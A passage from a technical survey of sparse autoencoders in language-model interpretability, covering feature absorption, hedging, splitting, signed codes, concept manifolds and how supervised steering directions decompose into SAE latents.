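The ReLU itself doesn't force a general concept to be split among specific latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when a single ReLU latent can fire on every example of a concept and on nothing else. Because a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, it can do this exactly when the convex hull of the examples (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them) does not touch the convex hull of everything else. A linear probe needs essentially the same condition to classify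 without error, so if a probe can separate positive texts from the rest perfectly, a single ReLU latent with suitable encoder weights could too. The theorem doesn't cover whether training finds those weights, and in the sentiment example the sparsity penalty steers training away from them. TopK adds a further obstacle, because it sets a latent with a positive value to zero if enough other latents are stronger.

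Zhang and colleagues also analyse groups of latents, where a group counts as active only if all its members are. Such groups help when each latent fires too widely, but they can't detect an absorbed concept reliably, because any one of the eleven latents may be the only one that fires for it. Detecting the concept calls for a classifier that adds latents together, such as a k-sparse probe, which is a linear probe limited to $k$ latents.

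### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a cleaner test than sentiment because nobody disputes which letter a word starts with. Words and their first letters also form a strict hierarchy, since every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a linear probe on it for each letter of the alphabet. Then they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, for the latent whose encoder direction best matched each probe.

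For most letters one or two latents stood out, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 score. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as the S latent normally is, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

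To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time, keeping the reconstruction error in place. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Removing only the part of its contribution that does not lie along the probe direction had no significant effect. The model therefore used the small part of the "short" latent that points along the probe to identify the first letter.

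Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measure, the absorption rate. They first found the latent, or small set of latents, that serves as the main classifier for a letter. They then collected the words on which all of these stay silent although the probe is correct. Such a word counts as a case of absorption if two conditions hold:

- the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe;
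- its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. The measure probably understates absorption because it ignores general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablation at the word itself has little effect.

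*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relaxes these requirements and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It replaces the ablation with a simpler rule for full absorption, which requires one other latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. The rule takes less computation, but it provides no evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

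In an experiment that bears on the steering test, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual value. In layers 7 to 9, edits with the best SAEs often changed the model's answer, and SAEs with 16,000 latents did better than those with 65,000. These results are averages, and the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive has no effect, but they didn't check which of the unchanged words were absorbed.

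Absorption is more likely for first letters than for sentiment, because every common word can have its own latent and its first letter never changes, whereas few words are positive in every context. The experiments show that absorption happens in trained SAEs and that the model relies on the absorbed part, but we can infer little about sentiment from the rates.

### Wider dictionaries and feature splitting

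Absorption requires a latent for the specific concept, so a wider dictionary creates more opportunities for absorption. If the specific contexts cover every occurrence of the general concept, the general latent is no longer needed. In the sentiment example, if the contexts covered all positive texts instead of 80%, the dictionary would need only the ten merged latents instead of eleven latents. Each text would still activate one latent. This is one way feature splitting can arise.

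In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They detected such splits with k-sparse probes. If giving the probe one more latent raises its F1 score by more than 0.03, the new latent probably covers a separate part of the concept. By this measure, sparser SAEs split letters more often.

This kind of splitting is fairly harmless for detection. Someone who finds both latents can combine them to cover the whole concept, and may even prefer the finer distinction. Absorption is harder to spot, because the general latent's strongest examples don't show which words it misses.

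A wide dictionary can also merge concepts that have no hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this feature composition and gives the example of one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The combined latent represents a red triangle with one active latent instead of two, at the same reconstruction error. In the synthetic test with four independent concepts, the SAE had exactly four latents, so it had none to spare for combinations. For sentiment, the equivalent would be a latent that accurately detects positive reviews of horror films but doesn't help someone find positive reviews in general.

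### Narrow dictionaries and feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a narrow SAE, which might reduce absorption, has a different fault. When an SAE has too few latents for two correlated concepts, the latent for one picks up part of the other.

The smallest case has a single latent. Suppose the general concept appears alone on 20% of inputs and together with the specific concept on 5%. If the latent's decoder direction has length one, with a component $a$ along $p$ and $b$ along $c$, the average squared error it removes is

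$$0.20\,a^2 + 0.05\,(a + b)^2.$$

A pure general latent, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, removes 0.25 of a total error of 0.30. The best direction has $b \approx 0.24a$ and removes 0.262, which cuts the remaining error from 0.05 to 0.038. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this problem similarly learned a latent with a specific component about a quarter the size of the general one. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove the specific component, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often.

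Hedging requires only that the two concepts be correlated. When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second concept. When they were positively correlated without forming a hierarchy, a strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing. In both cases, giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
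| Relation between concepts | The specific one (nearly) always comes with the general one | Any correlation |
| Latents in the dictionary | One for each concept | One for only one of them |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent in specific contexts | Direction includes part of another concept |
| Effect of more latents | Worse | Better |

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents now represent. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, beyond the shift expected for random directions.

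Tests on Gemma-2-2B used SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it never reached zero at any size tested. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one that responded to the HTML attribute those links use.

A narrow SAE could thus have a general sentiment latent with good recall, but the latent's direction would include some of whatever tends to accompany praise in the training text. Choosing the width means choosing between a latent that misses some instances of sentiment and one that mixes sentiment with correlated features, and SAEs of intermediate width probably have both problems.

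### The number of active latents

L0 poses a similar problem. Researchers usually treat it as a free choice, plot reconstruction error against it, and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that this comparison can lead them to reject a correct dictionary.

In one experiment on synthetic data with 50 correlated concepts, 11 of them present on an average input, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned latents that mixed correlated concepts, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. When too few latents can be active, each active latent reduces the error more if it also includes a little of the concepts that tend to occur with its own. A smaller test with five concepts started training from the correct dictionary, with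 L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary.

In the 50-concept test, setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents but left many correct ones, while setting it too low affected every latent. An SAE that began training with L0 too low did not fully recover when the researchers raised L0 to the right value.

For real models, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. Probe performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the SAEs in Delisle and Tan's sentiment tests kept 64 latents active. If the best L0 is similar for Delisle and Tan's models, some of the scatter in their results may come from allowing too few active latents.

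The best L0 varies, so 200 should not be treated as correct in general. In the first-letter experiments, single latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. A probe that uses several latents can work even if each is imprecise, so its best L0 may be higher than the best L0 for finding a single good latent. Too high an L0 can also make an SAE recover fewer concepts. In a synthetic experiment with 128 concepts, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and only 23.4% with 50.

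### One activation at a time

Every penalty discussed so far is computed separately for each activation and then summed over tokens, so the total penalty doesn't depend on whether the same latent represents a concept from one token to the next. *C²R* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of both splitting and absorption. It adds a term to the loss that rewards consistency across samples, and it reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality.

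The same problem is visible in image models, which divide a picture into patches and produce one activation per patch. An SAE trained on these activations may use one latent for part of a lawn and another for the rest, or leave holes in the middle of an object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this partly to an assumption implicit in the SAE's loss. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable code under a statistical model in which each patch selects its concepts independently of its neighbours. Shuffling the patches of every image would not change the loss.

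Real images violate this assumption. In DINOv2, an image model, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image. Mencattini and colleagues therefore designed an SAE whose code has two parts. The loss penalizes differences between neighbouring patches in the first part, which suits areas such as grass or sky. The second part captures local details such as edges. On synthetic images with known concepts, this design recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched labelled concepts and regions more closely. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

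The assumption is that neighbouring patches are independent, not that concepts are, so the result doesn't explain why sentiment and "masterpiece" would share a latent. It also doesn't show that the assumption alone causes fragmentation. A penalty for breaking up regions could suppress fragments whatever produced them, and Mencattini and colleagues name a second cause, which is that mixed latents can give the best reconstruction at a fixed sparsity.

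Still, text has a comparable structure. A reviewer's attitude often persists for many sentences while the individual words change, and the training objective of a standard SAE does not reward representing that attitude with the same latent throughout. It is an open question whether a penalty of this kind would produce a general sentiment latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption changes the reconstruction target instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several SAEs of increasing size inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. With $\hat{x}_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

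$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m(z) \Big),$$

where $S_m$ applies the sparsity penalty to the first $m$ latents only.

In the earlier example, suppose the first level contains only the general latent. On a text with activation $p + c$, that level has a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires, because $c$ is missing, and 2 if it does not. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, and this increase is larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless that penalty is weighted very heavily.

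In tests on language models, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, splitting and composition on the benchmark suite SAEBench, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They also tend to rank first or near first in sparse probing and in removing a chosen concept, and they still score well as the dictionary grows. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the loss in reconstruction quality as minor. However, training takes more computation, and separate runs don't reliably produce the same general latents.

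The first level is a very narrow SAE, so its latents mix in parts of correlated concepts, a less obvious drawback called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observed that hedging adds a positive component of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. They gave each level's loss its own weight so that the two might cancel. In a synthetic test with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect SAE. But when the specific concepts differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all three.

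On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and one test of selective removal, and it still scored well on absorption. On a second test of selective removal, which should measure much the same thing as the first, heavier weights on the inner levels gave better results. The researchers could not fully explain why the two tests disagreed.

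The general latent can also be unreliable when it does fire. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, where the general latent does not fire, from soft absorption, where it fires more weakly the more strongly a specific latent fires. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. A latent with soft absorption could detect that a review is positive but give a poor estimate of how positive it is. The paper suggests that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one, which fits the evidence that many SAEs have too low an L0.

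The sparsity penalty may also suppress specific latents. *HiPACE* (2026) argues, under simplifying assumptions, that once a general latent is in place, a specific latent is worth activating only if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$, the penalty for one more active latent. For a specific component of strength $\alpha$, this means $\lambda < \alpha^2$, a stricter condition than in a standard SAE. Weak distinctions within a general concept would then disappear sooner.

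For sentiment, a Matryoshka SAE helps only if one of its early levels includes a general sentiment latent. The first level in the Gemma-2-2B experiments had room for 128 latents, and which ones it includes depends on how much squared error they remove. If sentiment accounts for as little of the variance as it did in the toy examples, its latent would first appear in a later, wider level, which would already have room for many of the specific latents that can absorb it.

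## Concepts that have two ends or vary continuously

Even if an SAE had room for a general sentiment latent, that latent could not represent the full range of sentiment. Sentiment runs from negative through neutral to positive, but a latent can only add its decoder direction to the reconstruction or leave it out.

Let $v$ be a unit vector for sentiment. Suppose a good review adds $+v$ to the activation, a bad review adds $-v$ and neutral text adds nothing. A supervised direction reads all three with one signed number, since $v \cdot x$ is $+1$, $-1$ or 0. A latent with decoder direction $v$ has the value 1 on the good review, but it would need the value $-1$ on the bad one. The closest it can get is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1, the same as having no latent at all. The SAE therefore needs a second latent that points along $-v$:

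$$\text{good: } 1 \cdot v + 0 \cdot (-v), \qquad \text{bad: } 0 \cdot v + 1 \cdot (-v).$$

A single latent could represent both ends of sentiment if training shifted $b_{\text{pre}}$, the offset the SAE adds to every reconstruction, by $-v$. The latent would then have the value 0 on bad reviews, 1 on neutral text and 2 on good reviews. But if 90% of tokens are neutral and 5% lie at each end, this latent fires on 95% of tokens with an average value of 1, whereas the opposed pair fires on 10% with an average of 0.1. The sparsity penalty therefore strongly favours the pair. On a dataset of only good and bad reviews in equal numbers, the single latent would be sparser.

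Splitting an axis into two latents does limited harm to isolation. The latent for good reviews can still have perfect precision and recall for positive sentiment, and a probe that uses only this latent can separate praise from complaint, because the latent is inactive on complaints. The probe fails only when it must also distinguish complaints from neutral text. The split affects steering more. Setting the latent to zero makes a good review neutral, not hostile. To make it hostile, a researcher has to activate the other latent or set the first one to a negative value, which the encoder never produces. Requiring latents to be nonnegative can thus double the number of latents for sentiment, but it doesn't explain why Delisle and Tan's probes improved so much with twenty latents.

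### One axis or two directions

"One bipolar axis" and "a positive and a negative direction" can be two descriptions of the same plane. Let $r$ be a vector for how strongly a text expresses any feeling, and $q$ a vector for its polarity. Praise is then $r + q$ and complaint is $r - q$, and any mixture of strength and polarity is also a mixture of the two ends:

$$\alpha r + \beta q = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}(r + q) + \frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}(r - q).$$

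Subtracting the average complaint from the average praise gives $2q$, so the difference in means keeps polarity and cancels strength. An SAE with one latent for praise and another for complaint covers the same plane of polarity and strength in different coordinates.

The two ends need not point in opposite directions. Suppose $r$ and $q$ are perpendicular and the ends are $r + q$ and $r - q$. If $r$ and $q$ are equally long, the ends are also perpendicular. If $r$ is half as long as $q$, the ends have a cosine similarity of $-0.6$, and they are exactly opposed only if $r$ is zero. Someone who searches a dictionary for exactly opposed decoder directions could therefore overlook a pair of sentiment latents.

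Allowing negative values wouldn't necessarily produce a polarity latent either. A signed code with separate latents for $r$ and $q$ needs two active latents on every review, while a code with a latent for each end needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the two ends, just as it favours merged latents in absorption. The better pair of coordinates for describing a model depends on whether the model processes praise and complaint differently.

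### Opposed pairs in trained SAEs

Trained SAEs do contain opposed pairs, mainly among latents that fire very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. They gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(w_i, w_j\big)\cdot \cos\big(d_i, d_j\big),$$

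where $w$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has both directions nearly reversed, because the product of two cosines near $-1$ is near 1. (Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates.)

Latents that fired more often had higher scores. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9, so the SAE was using two latents to reconstruct one line. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

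Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect, so the dense directions are in the activations themselves. Each direction takes up two latents, probably because a latent's activation can't be negative.

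Few of the lines that these pairs reconstruct are concepts like sentiment. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others change their meaning with the context. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs moved the model's continuations towards what each end represented in that text. A judge model rated about 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Two opposed latents therefore don't prove that there is an axis with a fixed meaning.

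Sentiment might not produce such a neat pair of opposite latents. A quantity like position has a value at every token, so both halves of its line are in constant use. Strong sentiment is absent from most tokens, so its latents may fire rarely, and antipodality was much weaker among rarely firing latents.

### SAEs that allow negative values

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that requiring a non-negative code breaks up concepts such as positive versus negative sentiment. They show that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, with different sparsity penalties but the same requirement that $z_i \geq 0$. Dropping that requirement from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and their signs. In sentences that differed by a single word, one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man"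 and negative for "woman".

Among AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on four models, at two layers each, AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error. It scored best in six of the eight cases on sparse probing, and in all eight on a test of removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier by altering a few latents.

Zhu and colleagues also compared AbsTopK with the difference in means for steering models towards safer answers, using four layers across Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the difference in means scored higher on three layers and AbsTopK on one, by at most one percentage point. Both methods reduced general knowledge by similar amounts. For this one behaviour, an AbsTopK latent steered about as well as a direction fitted with labels.

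An independent test was less favourable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, first used synthetic data in which every concept could take either sign, where AbsTopK cut the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318. On real activations it did worse than TopK:

| Pythia-160M, layer 12 | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
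| Similarity of dictionaries from two training runs | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap of active latents between two runs | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Removal of an unwanted correlation | 0.381 | 0.330 |

The reconstruction error also rose on the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree on reconstruction because of differences in training, and that the removal test may favour TopK because it sets latents to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only in a non-negative code. The studies also used different sparsity levels. AbsTopK's clearest advantage here is stability across runs. If two latents in a TopK dictionary can share one line, separate runs have more ways to divide that line between them.

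In a second signed design, from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026), each latent outputs zero when its input is in a zone around zero, a positive value above that zone and a negative value below it. If a fraction $p$ of all concepts come in exactly opposed pairs, a signed dictionary needs $1 - p/2$ times as many latents as a non-negative one, or half as many if every concept has an opposite. On synthetic data with 128 signed axes, the signed SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.00996, the same as a non-negative SAE with 256. A non-negative SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.0130, and its estimates for the negative ends of the axes were almost unrelated to the true values.

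That benchmark is the best case for a signed code, because every concept in it has an opposite. On Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, the researchers compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to a non-negative one with 32,768. In the residual stream, the shares of variance the two SAEs explained differed by at most 0.001. But over 40% of the wider SAE's latents never fired on SmolLM3-3B, and over half never fired on Pythia-1B, so the signed SAE was matching far fewer working latents than 32,768. A non-negative SAE with 16,384 latents did just as well as the signed one. Signed latents improved reconstruction only on MLP outputs, and made it slightly worse on attention outputs.

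Latents that use both signs don't always represent opposites. In the residual stream of Pythia-1B, at least 48% of the signed latents fired substantially in both directions, yet Wieciech and colleagues classed only 5 of the top 64 as bipolar. One latent they present as bipolar, from the attention outputs, fires in one direction for the name "Parent Revolution" and in the other for media owned by Rupert Murdoch. A signed SAE can evidently save space by using one latent for two loosely related concepts. The study included no probing or steering, so it doesn't show whether signed codes isolate concepts better.

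### Intensity and curved sets of activations

A non-negative code can represent a concept that varies only in intensity. If "good", "great" and "superb" add increasing amounts of one vector, a single latent can represent them with increasing values, although a threshold or TopK may set the weakest values to zero. This becomes harder when the direction also changes with intensity.

Suppose polarity runs from $t = -1$ for outrage to $t = 1$ for delight, and strength of feeling grows towards both ends. With polarity along $q$ and strength along $r$, the activation is $tq + t^2 r$, which traces a parabola. An SAE can span this curve with three latents, for $q$, $-q$ and $r$, whose values change smoothly along it. It can also tile the curve with separate latents for outrage, mild disappointment, mild approval and delight. At $t = 1$ the spanning code has two active latents and the tiling code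 has one, so the sparsity penalty again favours the more specific latents. A linear probe doesn't face this choice, because $q$ alone separates the two halves of the curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for such curves, which they call manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week formed smooth low-dimensional shapes. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

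By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small set of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, rebuilds every point on it. They prove that this happens under three conditions:

- The dictionary contains $k$ latents whose decoder directions span exactly the $k$-dimensional space in which the manifold lies.
- No two decoder directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more, which is one third for a flat curve such as a circle.
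- The reconstruction error is small.

The theorem applies to an idealised procedure for choosing the active latents, not to a trained encoder, and it assumes that the right latents already exist. Ordinary SAEs have a further problem because their codes are non-negative. Such a code needs at least three latents to reach every point in a plane, and any exactly opposed pair in the dictionary violates the second condition.

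In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds, with four active at a time, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best when $k$ was near 4. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when $k$ was lower, and many redundant latents fired at each point when it was higher, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch) and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. None captured the manifolds compactly. When the researchers added latents one at a time in order of usefulness, the reconstruction of each manifold kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Individual latents covered overlapping parts of a curve. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the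 decade.

Latents that cover one manifold can be hard to find by comparing their decoder directions, because latents for distant parts of a curve may point quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other. The model grouped the latents for temperature, for colour and for political bias without labels. They don't report results for sentiment, but the method suits it because latents for delight and for outrage should rarely fire on the same token.

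### Which shapes each encoder can separate

The encoder also limits the set of activations on which a latent can fire. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out these limits for three common SAEs and for SpaDE, a design of their own that measures distances:

| SAE | Where a latent can fire | Concepts it can separate | Can use more latents for concepts with more dimensions |
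|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary cuts off from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | Within a range of angles, set by competition between latents | Those that differ in direction | No |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that lie far enough apart | Yes |

SpaDE gives each latent a point $w_i$ in activation space and computes

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2,$$

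where sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, most of them zero, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the code favours the nearest points.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat-boundary limit on clusters of points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that lay among the others. TopK did fairly poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions, while the other SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. SpaDE also had the most selective latents on DINOv2's activations for ten classes of images. In all these tests the concepts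 were mutually exclusive, which is rarely true of the concepts in a sentence.

On a straight sentiment scale, a ReLU latent can fire on everything favourable, but none can fire only on neutral text, because any flat boundary that includes the middle also includes one end. If strength of feeling has its own direction, as on the parabola, neutral text sits at the tip of the curve and a flat boundary can separate it from the rest. Mild praise is harder to isolate when it points in the same direction as strong praise. It lies between neutral text and strong praise, so a ReLU latent that fires on it must also fire on one of the two, and TopK can't separate mild from strong praise by angle. SpaDE can give mild and strong praise separate latents, which helps detect lukewarm reviews but divides the scale further. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised when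 the code is very sparse. A ReLU latent that rises from mild to strong praise would be better as a single measure of sentiment.

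## What a supervised direction adds together

Separate latents for mild and strong praise would both be more active on favourable reviews than on hostile ones, so both would contribute to the difference in means. We can work out how much each contributes, because every activation equals the SAE's offset, plus what the active latents add, plus the reconstruction error:

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e.$$

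Averaging over the positive texts $P$ and the negative texts $N$, then subtracting, cancels the offset:

$$v = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + \Delta_e, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[z_i] - \mathbb{E}_N[z_i], \qquad \Delta_e = \mathbb{E}_P[e] - \mathbb{E}_N[e].$$

The difference in means is therefore a sum of decoder directions, each weighted by how much its latent's average activity differs between the classes, plus the difference in mean reconstruction error. This holds for any SAE, even a badly trained one, because $e$ is defined as whatever the latents miss. A latent unrelated to sentiment still contributes if its average activity differs between the classes, while a latent that fires strongly cancels out if it is equally active in both. Random reconstruction error also averages out over many texts, but a concept that the SAE has dropped altogether remains in $\Delta_e$.

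The identity applies only to the difference in means. A linear probe gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, so its direction is generally a different sum.

### Eleven latents and one vector

Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the mean errors are equal. One latent's average activity differs between the classes by 0.5, and ten others differ by 0.3 each. Then

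$$\|v\| = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.3^2} = \sqrt{1.15} \approx 1.07, \qquad \cos(d_1, v) = \frac{0.5}{1.07} \approx 0.47.$$

No latent in the dictionary has a cosine similarity to $v$ above 0.47. Rebuilding $v$ with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would take nine of the eleven latents.

The participation ratio summarises how many latents contribute:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \Delta_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \Delta_i^4}.$$

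The effective number of latents is 1 if a single latent supplies the whole difference and $n$ if $n$ latents supply equal shares. For this vector, it is $1.15^2 / 0.1435 \approx 9.2$.

A ratio of nine doesn't mean that the model has nine concepts. In the earlier absorption example, the general latent (direction $p$) fired on 20% of positive texts and the ten merged latents ($p + c_j$) on 8% each. If none of them fires on negative texts, the identity gives

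$$v = 0.2\,p + \sum_{j=1}^{10} 0.08\,(p + c_j) = p + 0.08 \sum_{j=1}^{10} c_j.$$

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with $p$, yet its participation ratio is 8.7. Using the labels recovered a direction that the SAE had split across latents. Eleven perpendicular latents give almost the same ratio, so we cannot use it to tell a single split direction from a collection of separate ones.

Comparing the latents with each other doesn't settle the matter either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activity are independent. Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can share a decoder direction but have unrelated activity, or have perpendicular directions but fire in the same pattern. The paper therefore also compares how each latent changes the model's output.

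### The case that the direction is a mixture

The identity also supports a strong defence of SAEs, because it shows that $v$ depends on the dataset as well as the label. If the favourable reviews in a sample are mostly of comedies and the unfavourable ones mostly of horror films, latents for genre will have nonzero $\Delta_i$, and $v$ will include genre. A different sample would give a different vector from the same model and dictionary. On this view, the SAE shows the parts of a vector that never represented a single concept, so the split is not a failure to isolate one.

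Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and skewed the training examples so that about 90% came from one group of topics. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average of all the class means from the mean of the concept's texts. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for nearly three quarters of its squared length. The steering score, which has a maximum of 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583. Few real datasets are this skewed, but the experiment shows that a confound can dominate a supervised direction.

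Ordinary datasets can produce mixtures too. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts, then trained an SAE with 16 latents on the difference within each pair. For a contrast between medical texts and general instructions, the latents left after filtering covered narrower subjects such as cell signalling, treatments and research studies. For a contrast between unsafe and safe answers, they included one for rejecting requests, which opposed the rest of the steering vector.

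To compare the SAE's narrow directions with the full difference in means, they steered a model with each on 128 instructions. A second model named the most prominent concept each answer had gained. In seven of eight comparisons, the named concepts were more alike for the SAE's directions (average similarity 0.29–0.55) than for the difference in means (0.14–0.24). In the eighth, the difference in means was already narrow and mostly concerned cyberattacks. Filtering explains part of the gain, since randomly chosen differences that passed the same filter also did better than the full difference in means. The medical contrast was also very broad, so the result is weaker evidence about a narrower label such as sentiment.

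### A mixture can still be one variable

The reply is that the model's later layers read the activation, not the SAE's code. Suppose a later component responds to the activation through a single weight vector $w$. It receives

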